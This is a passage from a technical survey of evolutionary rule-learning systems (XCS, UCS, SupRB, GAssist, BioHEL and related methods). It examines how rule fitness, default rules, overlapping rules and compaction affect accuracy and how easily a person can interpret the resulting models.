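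Because XCS learns the payoff of every action, half of a finished model may consist of rules whose conclusions are always wrong. These rules are useful to XCS, but a reader who prints the conditions and conclusions without the predicted payoffs will see pairs of rules that contradict each other.

UCS, a version of XCS for tasks in which the right class is known during training, avoids these pairs. In its original form, a well-tested rule's fitness is the share of its classifications that are right, raised to a power ν, so a rule that is always wrong gets zero. With the usual power of 10, a rule that is right half of the time has a fitness of about 0.001. A milder preference for accurate rules was evidently not enough, at least on the eleven-digit multiplexer. Kovacs and colleagues report that UCS with a power of 5 never improved on its initial random accuracy on that problem, while with powers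 of 10 or more it reached 100% on the training data.

In *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, Kovacs attributes much of the difference between XCS and strength-based systems to overgeneral rules, which are right in some of the cases they match and wrong in others. A default is an overgeneral rule with exceptions that correct it. XCS scores each rule separately from its exceptions, so it can't distinguish useful defaults from other overgeneral rules.

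Noisy data are harder for XCS. In the constructed example with attributes A and B, even the best rules are right on only 90% of cases, so they all fall far short of the threshold. XCS still prefers "if A and not B, then 0", which includes the exception in its condition, to "if A, then 0", because the first rule's κ is about 69 times the second's. But neither rule counts as accurate unless the user raises ε₀ above 180. Bull notes that ZCS, a simpler strength-based system that Wilson published in 1994, has outperformed XCS in some noisy tasks.

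### A complete set of accurate rules

In *XCS and the Monk's Problems*, Saxon and Barry examined the rules that XCS had found as well as its percentage of right answers. In the Monk's problems, a learner classifies 432 artificial robots by six attributes. In the first problem, a robot belongs to class 1 if its jacket is red or if its head and body have the same shape. Saxon and Barry coded each robot as ten binary digits and ran XCS ten times, with room for 400 rules, counting copies.

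XCS learned the task after about 10,000 trials. It performed about as well as neural networks and the rule learner CN2, and better than the ID3 family of decision trees. Saxon and Barry had worked out beforehand the smallest complete set of general, accurate rules, which has twelve rules, or 24 with their always-wrong partners. All ten final populations contained this set.

This inspection is better evidence than the score alone. Kovacs and Kerber's *High Classification Accuracy Does Not Imply Effective Genetic Search* shows that a system can classify small Boolean functions accurately using only the random rules it starts with, so a high score on such a task doesn't establish that the evolutionary search found anything. In Saxon and Barry's runs, XCS did find the intended rules.

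A default could reduce the twelve rules to five. Four of the twelve give 1, one for a red jacket and three for the possible matching shapes, and the other eight give 0. An ordered list could keep the first four and replace the other eight with "otherwise 0". Without a default, XCS has to describe every part of class 0 in positive terms. One of its rules, #1####0#1#, covers two of the three non-red jacket colours and one way in which head and body can differ. XCS needs eight rules to express "the jacket isn't red and the shapes differ", partly because the binary code has no single string for it.

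In return, each of the eight is right wherever it matches. A reader can check any one of them against every robot that fits it, without first working out which robots an earlier rule has classified. Match coverage and effective coverage are the same because no rule overrides another, so stand-alone accuracy is the figure to check. Adding or deleting other rules may change the model's answers but cannot make #1####0#1# false.

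The rules overlap even in this minimal set. Some robots match four of the eight rules at once, all with the conclusion 0. Deleting one of the four changes nothing for such a robot, but it may leave another robot without a matching rule. So a rule can be correct and still be unnecessary for most of the cases a reader would use to check it.

### How several rules produce one answer

If every matching rule is fully accurate, the averaging in XCS has little effect, because the rules for each action predict nearly the same payoff. A real population also contains young and inaccurate rules, and how much they affect the average depends on their weights.

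UCS calculates the support for a class as the average fitness of the matching rules that propose it, then chooses the class with the most support. Suppose two matching rules propose class 0, one always right and the other right half of the time, and a third rule, right on 80% of its cases, proposes class 1. With ν = 1, class 0 averages 0.75 and class 1 averages 0.8, so UCS chooses class 1. Changing only ν, to 10, makes the averages about 0.50 and 0.11, so UCS chooses class 0. With ν = 1, deleting the weaker rule for class 0 would also reverse the choice, because that class's average would rise to 1.

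To reproduce a prediction, a reader needs the weights and the voting formula as well as the rules. Kovacs and colleagues show that a higher ν reduces the influence of inaccurate rules. In the limit, only perfect rules vote, which would make each answer easier to justify but would discard every rule in a noisy task.

Fitness can be a misleading measure of a single rule. If two fully accurate rules match exactly the same cases, propose the same action and have the same number of copies, each has a fitness of 0.5. Deleting one raises the other's fitness to 1, although the remaining rule is no more reliable than before. An auditor of XCS learns more about a rule from its predicted payoff, its error and the number of cases behind those estimates. A rule that XCS has tested five times can have an estimated error of zero and still be wrong on many cases. UCS allows for this by multiplying a rule's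 fitness by 0.01 until the rule has matched at least ten inputs.

XCSF, the version of XCS that predicts numbers, depends more on the vote. Each XCSF rule has its own linear formula for a region of the inputs, and the output is the fitness-weighted average of all matching formulas. If two rules match, one giving 10 with a fitness of 0.6 and the other giving 14 with a fitness of 0.2, the output is 11, which neither rule gives. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026) describes the same average in current versions of XCSF and says that the rules collectively partition the input space. "Partition" has a weaker meaning here than in a decision list, where exactly one rule decides each case.

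### Making the population smaller

Butz and colleagues describe XCSF solutions as redundant, with many similar and strongly overlapping rules. Saxon and Barry's populations were also larger than necessary, averaging 80 distinct rules, of which 24 belonged to the intended set. The other 56 had few copies and had been tested little, and Saxon and Barry attributed them to search that continued after XCS had solved the problem.

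XCS removes some redundancy during training by subsumption. A rule can subsume another with the same conclusion if it matches every input the other matches, has an error below the threshold, and has been tested often enough. For example, if the genetic algorithm produces 0##100 with the conclusion 1, and an established rule ###100 has the same conclusion, XCS discards the new rule and adds one to the general rule's copy count. A rule cannot subsume its exceptions, because they have a different conclusion. Overgeneral rules should be unable to subsume accurate ones, because their errors are too high.

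The amount of testing required is a weak point. Butz and colleagues set the minimum at 20 updates. A rule that is wrong on 1% of its cases has an 82% chance of making no mistakes in 20 independent cases, so it may look perfect when it absorbs a more specific rule that is always right. Later tests will raise its error, but by then the specific rule may be gone.

Compaction removes rules after training. Dropping the 56 leftover rules from an average Monk's population would shrink it by 70%, and dropping the twelve always-wrong partners as well would shrink it by 85%, leaving twelve rules. The number of copies is a convenient but not entirely safe guide to which rules to drop. In three of the ten runs, XCS found one of the necessary rules so late that it had relatively few copies, although it was perfectly accurate. A compaction method based only on copy counts might have deleted it.

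Butz and colleagues report a larger reduction for XCSF. Their method cut the population by 90% on average, with only marginally less accurate predictions. The result is for approximating smooth mathematical functions, so it doesn't show that classification models shrink as much. Even after a 90% cut, a population of 2,000 distinct rules would still have 200 to read.

Their method also changes what a condition means. Under ordinary matching, a rule applies to every case that satisfies its condition, regardless of the other rules. Butz and colleagues introduce closest classifier matching, in which only the rules nearest to a case match it, so the cases a rule applies to depend on which other rules are nearby. The compact model is shorter, but its rules are harder to check because they are less independent.

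The shape of the conditions also affects how many rules a model needs. Basic XCSF uses an interval for each input, so each condition is a box aligned with the input axes. Butz and colleagues found that this worked fairly well for a wave aligned with those axes, with an error of about 0.02 against a target of 0.01. On a tighter, diagonal wave, the error stayed well above the target and the population failed to shrink, because upright boxes fit diagonal bands poorly. They replaced the boxes with ellipsoids, which can be tilted to fit such bands. But the boundary of a tilted ellipsoid in seven dimensions is much harder to put into words than the intervals of a box.

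Newer systems continue to make conditions more flexible. *Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems* (2025) bases them on a four-parameter probability distribution, whereas an interval needs only its two ends. *Fuzzy-UCS Revisited* lets the form of the conditions adapt during learning. More flexible conditions may allow a model to use fewer rules, but showing that people understand the model better requires a test of readers, or at least a comparison that also counts what they have to work out within each rule.

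Another way to handle large rule populations is to summarise them. *Fuzzy-UCS Revisited* cites LCS-DIVE, an automated visualisation pipeline for finding complex associations in classification data. It also cites ExSTraCS 2.0, a Michigan-style system designed for larger problems, and a study that used a learning classifier system to investigate bladder cancer. That study looked for epistasis, where the effect of one gene depends on another, and for genetic heterogeneity, where different genes lead to the same disease in different patients. For such questions, a researcher may learn more from which attributes repeatedly appear together across the rules than from any single rule. The summary suggests what to investigate, but an auditor still needs the matching rules and their weights to explain the decision about one patient.

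### A default and its exception in one rule

XCS-DH gives each rule two conditions, which brings back a small default hierarchy while still requiring every rule to be accurate. Its abstract gives the example that all dogs are friendly except the neighbour's. Ordinary XCS scores "all dogs are friendly" without the exception, so the rule is inaccurate, whereas XCS-DH treats the whole statement as one rule with one error and one fitness.

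In the earlier pattern of 1### with the exception 1111, the rule 1### with the conclusion 0 is right on seven of its eight cases, so its error is about 219 and its κ about 2 × 10⁻⁸. XCS would have to replace it with three accurate rules, as in an unordered set. But a single rule that contains both 1### and the exception 1111 is never wrong, so its κ is 1.

Because XCS-DH scores only the pair, an exception gets credit for the mistakes it prevents, which Holland's credit scheme never rewarded. A good exception lowers the error of the whole rule, and a bad one raises it. XCS-DH in effect scores a set of two rules, while Pittsburgh-style systems apply the same solution to complete rule sets. Kovacs and colleagues describe credit assignment in Pittsburgh-style systems as much simpler than in Michigan-style systems.

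The second condition makes rules more expressive but enlarges the search space. With six binary inputs, there are 729 possible conditions over 0, 1 and #, but 531,441 ordered pairs of conditions. *XCS-DH* attributes the slower learning and larger populations on some Boolean functions to this growth. In the tests, the evolved rules showed a strong tendency to use the second condition. The results support XCS-DH more for problems with the right structure, such as the hard one on which it learned faster, than as a general replacement for XCS.

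Two conditions can hold only a minimal hierarchy, so the five-rule multiplexer hierarchy, with one default and four exceptions, doesn't fit into a single pair. If XCS-DH combined ###### with any one of the four exceptions, the pair would be wrong on 24 cases, and its fitness would be very low in competition with accurate rules. Deeper or wider hierarchies would need more conditions per rule and an even larger search space.

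The pair becomes the smallest unit an auditor can call correct. The exception is printed next to its default, so a reader doesn't have to search the rest of the model for it. But a single score for the pair can hide errors in either rule. Suppose the pair decides 100 cases, 20 of them by the exception, and gets ten wrong. If all ten mistakes are in the exception's cases, the exception is right on only 10 of 20 and the default is right on all 80. If all ten are in the default's cases, the default is right on 70 of 80 and the exception is right on all 20. The auditor can tell these apart by counting each rule's mistakes on the data, but the score that guided the evolutionary search is the same for both.

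## SupRB: finding rules first and combining them afterwards

XCS evolves new rules while its existing rules are making predictions together, and it usually ends up with many more rules than the task requires. SupRB, short for Supervised Rule-based Learning System, uses two separate searches. One finds good individual rules and adds them to a pool, and the other picks a small subset of the pool as the model. Heider, Stegherr and colleagues introduced this design in *Separating Rule Discovery and Global Solution Composition in a Learning Classifier System* (2022) to give users more direct control over the number and form of the rules.

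The general idea of finding rules first and combining them afterwards is older than SupRB. Heider and colleagues list hybrid systems from 2004 onwards that run a Michigan-style phase and a Pittsburgh-style phase one after the other, one inside the other, or in repeated cycles. SupRB evolves its rules one at a time, so they don't compete with each other during discovery.

### The two searches

SupRB predicts numbers using the same kind of rule as basic XCSF. Each rule has a box-shaped condition, made of intervals, and a linear formula. SupRB fits each formula to the training cases inside the box, with a penalty on large coefficients.

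To find a new rule, SupRB picks a training case, favouring those that the current model predicts badly, and places a box around it. It makes several randomly enlarged copies of the box (20 in the experiments), fits a formula in each, and continues from the copy with the highest fitness. When several rounds in a row bring no improvement, the best box so far joins the pool. A rule's fitness is

F = (1 + α²) × A × V / (α² × A + V), with A = exp(−β × MSE)

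MSE is the rule's mean squared error on the training cases it matches, so A is 1 for a perfect rule and falls towards 0 as the error grows, at a rate set by the constant β. V is the fraction of the input space inside the box, calculated by multiplying the fractions of each input's range that the intervals cover.

This is a weighted harmonic mean in which V has α² times the weight of A. With α = 0.05, a common setting, α² is 1/400, so V matters only when it is very small. A rule that makes no errors and covers half the range of one input and all of the others scores 0.998. But V shrinks quickly when many inputs have narrow intervals. A box that covers half the range of each of eight inputs takes up 1/256 of the space, so its rule scores 0.61 even if it makes no errors.

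The second search is a genetic algorithm. It represents a candidate model as a string of bits, one for each rule in the pool, where 1 means that the model includes the rule. A candidate's fitness has the same form as F, but A now comes from the error of the whole model, and a measure that rewards having few rules replaces V. Crossover and mutation can add or remove rules but never alter them. In the experiments, SupRB alternated between the two searches 32 times and added four rules each time, so the last selection was from a pool of 128.

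When several selected rules match a case, SupRB averages their predictions. Heider (2025), in *Disentangling the Model Selection Tasks for Improved Explainability*, gives the weight of rule k as

τₖ = nₖ / eₖ

where nₖ is the number of training cases the rule matches and eₖ is its error on them. The prediction for a case x is then

ŷ(x) = Σ τₖ fₖ(x) / Σ τₖ

where fₖ(x) is the result of rule k's linear formula and both sums run over the selected rules that match x. If none matches, SupRB predicts the mean of the training data, which therefore acts as a default rule.

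### What is independent about the scores

With independent rule fitness, a rule's score changes only if the rule itself changes. In *Investigating the Impact of Independent Rule Fitnesses in a Learning Classifier System*, Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022) contrast this with Pittsburgh-style systems, which usually change several rules at once and then score the whole set. If one rule improves while another gets worse, the set's score can hide the improvement, and the search may then discard the better rule.

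XCS scores individual rules, but a rule's fitness depends on the other rules in its action sets. Heider argues that this makes XCS harder to explain, because explaining why one rule has more weight than another means also examining the other rules in their action sets. In SupRB, the number of cases each rule matches and its error on them are enough to explain the difference. He also points out that only one mechanism adds rules to SupRB's pool, whereas several interacting mechanisms add, merge and delete rules in XCS. But he accepts that it is still hard to explain why an evolutionary search arrived at a particular box.

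The rules already in the model don't affect the score of a given box, but they do affect which boxes SupRB tries, because its search starts from cases that the current model predicts badly. With different rules, the search would probably have started elsewhere and found a different rule.

A high score also does not show that the model needs the rule, since the pool may contain an almost identical one. SupRB's second search determines which rules the model needs by scoring them only in combination.

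### Two overlapping rules

A constructed example shows how much a rule's influence can vary while its score stays the same. Suppose 100 training cases have one input x, spread evenly from 0 to 10. The target averages 0 for the 80 cases with x below 8 and 1 for the other 20, with a variance of 0.04 around each average. To simplify the arithmetic, each rule predicts a constant.

| Rule | Condition | Prediction | Cases matched | Error | Weight |
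|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | any x | 0.2 | 100 | 0.20 | 500 |
| B | x from 8 to 10 | 1 | 20 | 0.04 | 500 |
| C | x below 8 | 0 | 80 | 0.04 | 2,000 |

Rule B is as accurate as the noise allows. But if the model consists of A and B, both rules match every case with x of at least 8, and their weights are equal. The model predicts 0.6 there, and its error on B's cases is 0.20, five times B's own error. If C replaces A, B keeps the same condition, score and weight, but it alone determines the prediction for those cases, and the error falls to 0.04.

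| Selected rules | Prediction below 8 | Prediction from 8 | Error of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.104 |
| B only | 0.2 | 1 | 0.072 |
| B and C | 0 | 1 | 0.040 |

Removing A without replacing it also improves the model. SupRB predicts the training mean, 0.2, where no rule matches, so its prediction for cases below 8 is still 0.2. This value does less harm as a default than as a rule, because B overrides a default completely but is only averaged with another rule.

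The second search would reject the combination of A and B here, since B alone has a lower error and uses fewer rules. It can therefore correct for harmful overlaps if the pool contains a better alternative. The dependence between rules returns at this stage, because the search has to evaluate each rule by its effect alongside the others.

Rules often overlap in at least one real SupRB model. *SupRB in the Context of Rule-based Machine Learning Methods* (Heider, Stegherr and colleagues, 2023) prints one rule from a 23-rule model that predicts the strength of concrete. The model's rules each match 54 of about 772 training cases on average, so a case matches about 1.6 rules on average.

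The printed rule is fairly easy to interpret. Within its intervals, more cement and a greater age go with stronger concrete, and more water goes with weaker concrete. For one mixture, it predicts a strength of 38.39 megapascals, close to the measured 38.56, but the model's prediction may differ if other rules also match the mixture. The printed rule matched 84 training cases with an error of 0.0917, which gives it a weight of about 916. The most general rule in the model matched 240 cases. If that rule had the model's average error of 0.0751, its weight would be about 3,200. If both rules matched a mixture, the printed rule would then have only 22% of the weight in their average.

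### The comparison with XCSF

In 2022, Heider and colleagues compared SupRB and XCSF on four public data sets. Both systems used intervals and linear formulas. Each system ran 64 times on each data set, with eight random seeds for each of eight random splits. Each split held back a quarter of the cases for testing. The table gives the mean squared error on the test cases, with its standard deviation across runs, and the average number of rules. Always predicting the mean would give an error of about 1.

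| Data set | SupRB error | XCSF error | SupRB rules | XCSF rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0.067 ± 0.003 | 0.051 ± 0.003 | 2.7 | 2,253 |
| Airfoil noise | 0.190 ± 0.020 | 0.115 ± 0.120 | 26.4 | 962 |
| Concrete strength | 0.142 ± 0.020 | 0.169 ± 0.104 | 22.3 | 563 |
| Cooling load of buildings | 0.029 ± 0.011 | 0.039 ± 0.103 | 12.8 | 1,029 |

XCSF did significantly better on the first two data sets and SupRB on the last, cooling load, while the difference on concrete was not significant. SupRB's lead on cooling load came from a few very bad XCSF runs, since XCSF had the lower median error (0.014 against 0.026). A joint analysis of all four data sets gave a 63% probability that XCSF is more accurate, 28% that SupRB is, and 9% that they are practically equivalent. Heider and colleagues conclude that SupRB should count as XCSF's equal, which is generous, because an inconclusive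 test doesn't establish equality and XCSF was more than twice as likely as SupRB to be the more accurate.

The difference in size is much clearer, although the test probably exaggerates it. XCSF seems to have kept creating rules and deleting them soon afterwards, and its populations grew to the permitted maximum. The only compaction removed rules that had never matched a case, which cut the populations by about 10%. Even a further cut of 90%, the average reduction that Butz and colleagues reported for their own method, would leave XCSF with 56 to 225 rules, still more than SupRB on every data set.

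SupRB's results also varied less from run to run than XCSF's, whose standard deviation was five to ten times as large on three of the four data sets. The standard deviation combines the effects of random seeds and data splits, so it doesn't show which of them XCSF is more sensitive to. Runs with similar errors can still have different rules. The 2023 article reports that none of the systems it tested produced exactly the same model each time, even on the same split, so an auditor who approves one SupRB model would have to read the rules again after retraining.

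For that article, Heider and colleagues tuned the systems again and added decision trees and random forests, which average the predictions of many trees. XCSF now had a lower mean error than SupRB on cooling load as well, at 0.02 against 0.03, and SupRB did better only on concrete. SupRB was more accurate than single decision trees on three data sets. The random forests had the lowest error on three data sets, but they needed 91 to 228 trees. On airfoil noise, their error was 0.06, compared with 0.16 for SupRB.

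On cooling load, SupRB used 12 rules on average and the decision trees had 26 or 27 leaves, the end points that give the predictions. These counts aren't directly comparable, because each tree prediction comes from exactly one leaf, whereas a SupRB prediction can involve several rules. Each SupRB rule also takes longer to read. The concrete rule has eight intervals of two numbers each, eight coefficients and a constant, which makes 25 numbers, so a model with 22 such rules contains 550.

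SupRB's users set the balance between error and size in advance, through α, and get a single model. Heider keeps only one model because the rule search needs a current one to locate the errors. *On Finding Bi-objective Pareto-optimal Fraud Prevention Rule Sets for Fintech Applications* (2023) presents PORS, which also selects rules from an existing collection but is not a learning classifier system. PORS adds one rule at a time to subsets it has already found, producing a range of subsets with different compromises between two objectives. Users can compare these before choosing one.

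### What plant staff wanted from the rules

Heider and colleagues asked staff at the plastics company REHAU what they would need from a rule-based adviser. After a pilot interview with a director, they interviewed a process engineer, a manager from a second branch and two members of the data department. Two of the four had started as machine operators, but none was working as one at the time, so the findings about operators are second-hand.

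According to these interviews, operators who ask for an explanation want two or three sentences, without formulas or graphs. The whole model can be as large as necessary, but no more than about four rules should match a given situation, and only three or four inputs should have large weights. Process engineers want to study the complete model and would accept at most 15 to 20 rules for the plant's extrusion problem. The data specialists would rather have many dissimilar rules than rules that overlap a lot. Most interviewees preferred intervals or similarly simple conditions, but the head of the data department would accept more complex ones if someone analysed them afterwards.

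SupRB meets several of these wishes because it uses intervals and linear formulas and favours small models, but it doesn't directly restrict how many rules match a case. Its models for airfoil noise and concrete also exceed the process engineers' limit, though they set that limit for a different task. The interviewees saw no need to explain why a rule's boundaries lie where they do, so SupRB's simpler training process matters less to them than the finished model.

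The wish for fewer matching rules led Heider to test other ways of combining them. One variant averages only the fittest matching rules, with a limit of one to five. Another caps the number of matched cases that counts towards a rule's weight, so a very general rule can't dominate a more accurate, specific one just by matching more cases.

The limit makes each prediction quicker to read, but whether a rule contributes now depends on how its fitness compares with that of the other matching rules. With a limit of one, the fittest matching rule alone determines the prediction, and sorting the selected rules by fitness turns the model into an ordered rule list with the training mean as its default. In the constructed example, after rescaling the target to a variance of 1, B's fitness is about 0.67 and A's about 0.14 (with α = 0.05 and β = 2). B would then determine the prediction for every case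 from 8 upwards and A for the rest, so the two would form a default hierarchy. Heider considers weighted averages preferable for the kind of function these systems are meant to approximate.

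## GAssist: evolving whole ordered lists with a default rule

GAssist is a Pittsburgh-style system in which every member of the population is a decision list. It scores only complete lists, so it never has to divide credit between a default rule and its exceptions. Bacardit, Goldberg and Butz (2007), in *Improving the Performance of a Pittsburgh Learning Classifier System*, observed that these lists often evolve a default rule without being told to. They then tested whether GAssist does better with a default rule from the start, and which class that rule should predict.

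### How GAssist scores and trims a list

GAssist starts with a few hundred lists of 20 rules each and runs for up to 1,500 generations. Its score follows the minimum description length principle, which adds a model's complexity and its errors into a single cost. Bacardit and Krasnogor (2006), in *BioHEL*, give the formula as

fitness = W × TL + EL

TL (theory length) measures how complex the rules are, EL (exceptions length) measures the errors, and W is a weight that the system adjusts during the run. Lower values are better.

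GAssist also deletes rules that match no training case. Since matching stops at the first rule that fits, this should remove rules shadowed by earlier ones too. GAssist keeps up to three unused rules in each list so that crossover can disrupt some rules without harm. Any that remain in the finished list might still fire on new cases, even though no training evidence supports them.

When the default rule is explicit, crossover and mutation can't change it, and the deletion step can't remove it. The other rules, called regular rules here, are not allowed to predict the default class.

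This restriction makes two-class models much easier to read. All the regular rules then predict the same class, so they can't conflict, and their order can't change any answer. Whenever a regular rule matches a case, the model outputs that rule's class, so an auditor can check each regular rule against every case it matches. With three or more classes, regular rules can disagree, and their order matters again.

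### Nine rules instead of sixteen

Bacardit and colleagues illustrate the saving with the 11-digit multiplexer. It works like the six-digit version, except that the address is the first three digits and selects one of the other eight. An unordered set needs 16 rules, two for each address. The ordered list needs nine:

| Position | Condition | Output | Cases decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000####### | 0 | 128 |
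| 2 | 001#0###### | 0 | 128 |
| 3 to 8 | the same pattern for the other six addresses | 0 | 128 each |
| 9 | ########### | 1 | 1,024 |

Each of the first eight rules fixes four digits and leaves seven open, so it matches 2⁷ = 128 of the 2,048 possible inputs. Together they classify 1,024 inputs, and the default rule classifies the other 1,024. The default rule would be right on 50% of inputs if applied to all of them, but it is right on 100% of those that reach it.

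The first eight rules have different addresses, so they never overlap. Each rule's match coverage therefore equals its effective coverage, a reader can check each one alone, and their order among themselves doesn't matter. Only the default has to stay last, and as in the six-digit version, it makes mistakes if any other rule is missing.

### Which class should be the default?

Bacardit and colleagues ran GAssist 1,000 times without an explicit default on Glass, a standard data set of 214 cases in six classes. In 736 of the runs, it evolved a default anyway. These runs averaged 66.98% accuracy, hardly better than the 66.27% average for the runs that didn't. The default's class seemed to matter more, with averages from 59.40% for class 3 to 67.76% for class 2. But GAssist picked the classes itself, so a search that was going badly for other reasons may have been more likely to end with an unsuitable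 default.

Fixing the class in advance is a fairer test. Bacardit and colleagues tried the most common and the least common class on Glass and on Ionosphere, a two-class data set of 351 cases:

| Data set | Default class | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | not fixed | 79.9% | 66.4% | 6.4 |
| Glass | most common | 83.2% | 69.5% | 6.6 |
| Glass | least common | 80.6% | 66.7% | 7.2 |
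| Ionosphere | not fixed | 96.0% | 92.8% | 2.3 |
| Ionosphere | most common | 95.7% | 90.0% | 5.7 |
| Ionosphere | least common | 96.8% | 93.0% | 2.6 |

The most common class was the better default on Glass, but on Ionosphere the smaller class was better. Describing that smaller class took more than twice as many rules as describing the larger one, so the default was more useful for the class that was harder to describe, even though it had fewer cases. Choosing the most common class is simple, and Aïvodji and colleagues describe it as typical for rule lists, but it can be a mistake.

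Over 15 data sets, GAssist's average test accuracy was 78.8% without a fixed default class, 79.5% with the most common class as the default, and 79.3% with the least common. Running GAssist once with each of these two defaults and keeping the version with the higher training accuracy gave 79.8%, but took twice the computing time. This combined policy was significantly better than the original system on four data sets, and none of the alternatives was significantly better than it on any data set.

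On 13 of the 15 data sets, at least one policy for fixing the default improved on the original system. This count somewhat overstates the benefit, because the best policy for each data set is chosen by its test results. The gains tended to be larger where GAssist had seldom evolved a default by itself. On one data set where 36% of the original runs had a default, the best policy added 4.4 percentage points, and on another where 96% had one, it added nothing.

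In these tests, a fixed default made the lists slightly more accurate and slightly longer. The average length rose from 5.3 rules to 6.1 under the combined policy, although the multiplexer might lead readers to expect shorter lists.

GAssist can also choose the default class during the run. Each starting list gets a random default class, and the lists then compete. Early competition would favor lists that default to the larger class. On Ionosphere, a list with only a default rule is right on 64% of cases if it predicts the larger class and 36% if it predicts the smaller, although the smaller class is the better default in the end. GAssist therefore holds separate selection tournaments for each default class until the best lists for each default class have nearly the same training accuracy. With 400 lists instead of 300, this automatic method matched the combined policy at 79.7%.

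With 300 lists, however, all or nearly all runs produced the same default class on only five of the 15 data sets. On one two-class data set, the split was 51% to 49%. Lists with opposite defaults have regular rules for opposite classes, so two runs on the same data can produce models with no rules in common.

### Crossing two lists

Crossover between lists with different defaults usually produces much worse offspring. Suppose one parent solves the 11-digit multiplexer with eight rules that output 0 and a default of 1, and another solves it with eight rules that output 1 and a default of 0. A child takes the first parent's rules for addresses 000 to 011 and the second parent's rules for addresses 100 to 111. If its default is 1, it never outputs 0 for the last four addresses, and if its default is 0, it never outputs 1 for the first four. Either way, it gets 512 of the 2,048 cases wrong, so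 it is only 75% accurate.

Bacardit and colleagues call such offspring lethals and prevent them with restricted mating. GAssist picks the first parent at random and the second only from lists with the same default class. If no such list is left, it copies the first parent. Two perfect parents with the same default and the same order of addresses would have a perfect child after the cut described above. But lists with different defaults can't exchange useful rules. Bacardit and colleagues suggest that solving this problem might let the automatic method work with a smaller population.

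Even when the parents' defaults match, ordinary crossover can put a rule behind different predecessors and so change its effective coverage. *Smart Crossover Operator with Multiple Parents for a Pittsburgh Learning Classifier System* (Bacardit and Krasnogor, 2006) proposes a second kind of crossover that takes this into account. It collects the rules of several parents and records which training cases each rule gets right, gets wrong or doesn't match. It then starts with only a default rule and tries the other rules one by one in random order. It inserts each rule where it most improves the accuracy of the whole list, even if the rule itself would be more accurate elsewhere, and leaves out any rule that doesn't help anywhere.

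The result can depend on the order the rules arrive in. Suppose rule A is always right and matches exactly the cases that rules B and C match between them. If A arrives first, B and C add nothing and the list needs only one rule, but if B and C arrive first, the list keeps both and A adds nothing. To reduce this effect, the method repeats the process with several random orders and keeps the most accurate list, or the shorter one in a tie.

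An early version overfitted one small medical data set. In its worst configuration, training accuracy rose by 5.8% and the number of rules doubled, while test accuracy fell by 6.1%. Bacardit and Krasnogor then removed rules that matched only a few cases. The revised version was more accurate than ordinary crossover on 16 of 25 data sets, four of them significantly, and was never significantly worse.

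### BioHEL: building the list one rule at a time

Scoring whole lists becomes difficult when a problem needs hundreds of rules. BioHEL, which Bacardit and Krasnogor developed from GAssist for large biological data sets, evolves one rule at a time. After each search, it adds the best rule to the list, removes the training cases that the rule matches, and searches again on the rest. It stops when it can't find a rule that does better than the default. In a two-class task, a rule needs at least 50% accuracy to do so.

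Like the ordered version of CN2, BioHEL scores each rule by its accuracy at its position in the list. The score also rewards coverage, but a rule gets most of that reward once it reaches a minimum coverage. In the first tests, a rule got 90% of the coverage reward by matching 0.25% of the training cases. This prevents rules that match very few cases without pushing the search too strongly towards general but inaccurate ones.

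BioHEL solved the 11-digit and 20-digit multiplexers with 100% accuracy but didn't find the shortest list for either. Bacardit and Krasnogor attribute this to BioHEL having no score for the whole list, and to other rules being just as accurate and general as the ideal ones. For example, 00#00###### with the output 0 matches 128 inputs and is always right, like the ideal rule 0000#######. But it covers only half of the inputs with output 0 for each of two addresses. BioHEL then needs two more rules for the other halves, so it uses three rules instead of two. GAssist scores the complete list, so it can detect the extra rule.

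On a harder artificial problem, which combines a multiplexer with a parity test, BioHEL reached 99.9% accuracy with about 330 rules instead of the ideal 256 and a default. GAssist never exceeded 70% there. The benefit was much smaller on two protein-structure tasks:

| Task | GAssist accuracy | GAssist rules | BioHEL accuracy | BioHEL rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First protein task | 71.93% | 2.0 | 73.86% | 68.4 |
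| Second protein task | 76.04% | 5.0 | 76.91% | 86.2 |

For the first task, GAssist needs one regular rule and a default, and BioHEL's extra 66 rules add less than two percentage points. Anyone auditing the model might reasonably prefer the shorter list.

### What a default rule leaves unexplained

A default rule gives no positive reason for its class. For example, Aïvodji and colleagues print a rule list, learned from census data, that predicts whether someone's salary is high or low. A single person without a large capital gain gets "low" from a rule that includes marital status. A married person can also get "low", but only because none of the five regular rules applies.

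In the multiplexer, a reader can still work out which input digits justify the default rule's output. If an input begins with 0001, the only regular rule with the address 000 does not match because the selected digit is 1, and these four digits guarantee the output 1. This takes much more work when rules overlap and test several attributes.

In *Phase-Alternation and Tree-Initialization to Facilitate Interpretable Rule-based Machine Learning*, Lipschutz-Villa, Bandhey and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to default rules and measure how often models rely on them. Their system, HEROS, searches for rules and rule sets separately, as SupRB does, and produces models with no rule order or default rule. They compared it with BioHEL and with RIPPER, a non-evolutionary rule learner that also uses a default. The table gives results for the original version of HEROS and for BioHEL with a final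 step that prunes and reorders the rules. The simulated genetic data have 100 attributes, only one of which matters, and enough noise to limit accuracy to about 84%.

| Task | System | Test accuracy | Rules | Cases matched by a non-default rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11-digit multiplexer | HEROS | 99.2% | 19.4 | 99.8% |
| 11-digit multiplexer | BioHEL | 100% | 9.3 | 50.0% |
| 20-digit multiplexer | HEROS | 88.8% | 115.4 | 99.1% |
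| 20-digit multiplexer | BioHEL | 100% | 16.9 | 50.0% |
| Simulated genetic data | HEROS | 82.6% | 70.2 | 99.8% |
| Simulated genetic data | BioHEL | 63.5% | 75.4 | 32.9% |
| Simulated genetic data | RIPPER | 81.8% | 5.7 | 45.7% |

On the multiplexers, the default halves the number of rules an ideal model needs, and BioHEL gets close to that number. But half of its answers come from the default, which gives no positive reason for them. HEROS has a matching rule for nearly every case, but on the 20-digit problem it uses 115 rules when it needs only 32, and it is less accurate. On the genetic data, BioHEL leaves two thirds of the cases to the default even with 75 rules. RIPPER also relies heavily on its default there but almost matches HEROS with fewer than six rules, so the default alone can't explain BioHEL's poor result.

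The same choice arises in recent methods that evolve rules to explain other models. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) evolves complete rule sets that imitate a neural network. The default rule outputs the most common class, so that the other rules can describe exceptions such as signs of a disease. Mutation can change the default or reorder the rules. However, all the matching rules vote, so reordering them shouldn't change the answers, whereas in GAssist it can.

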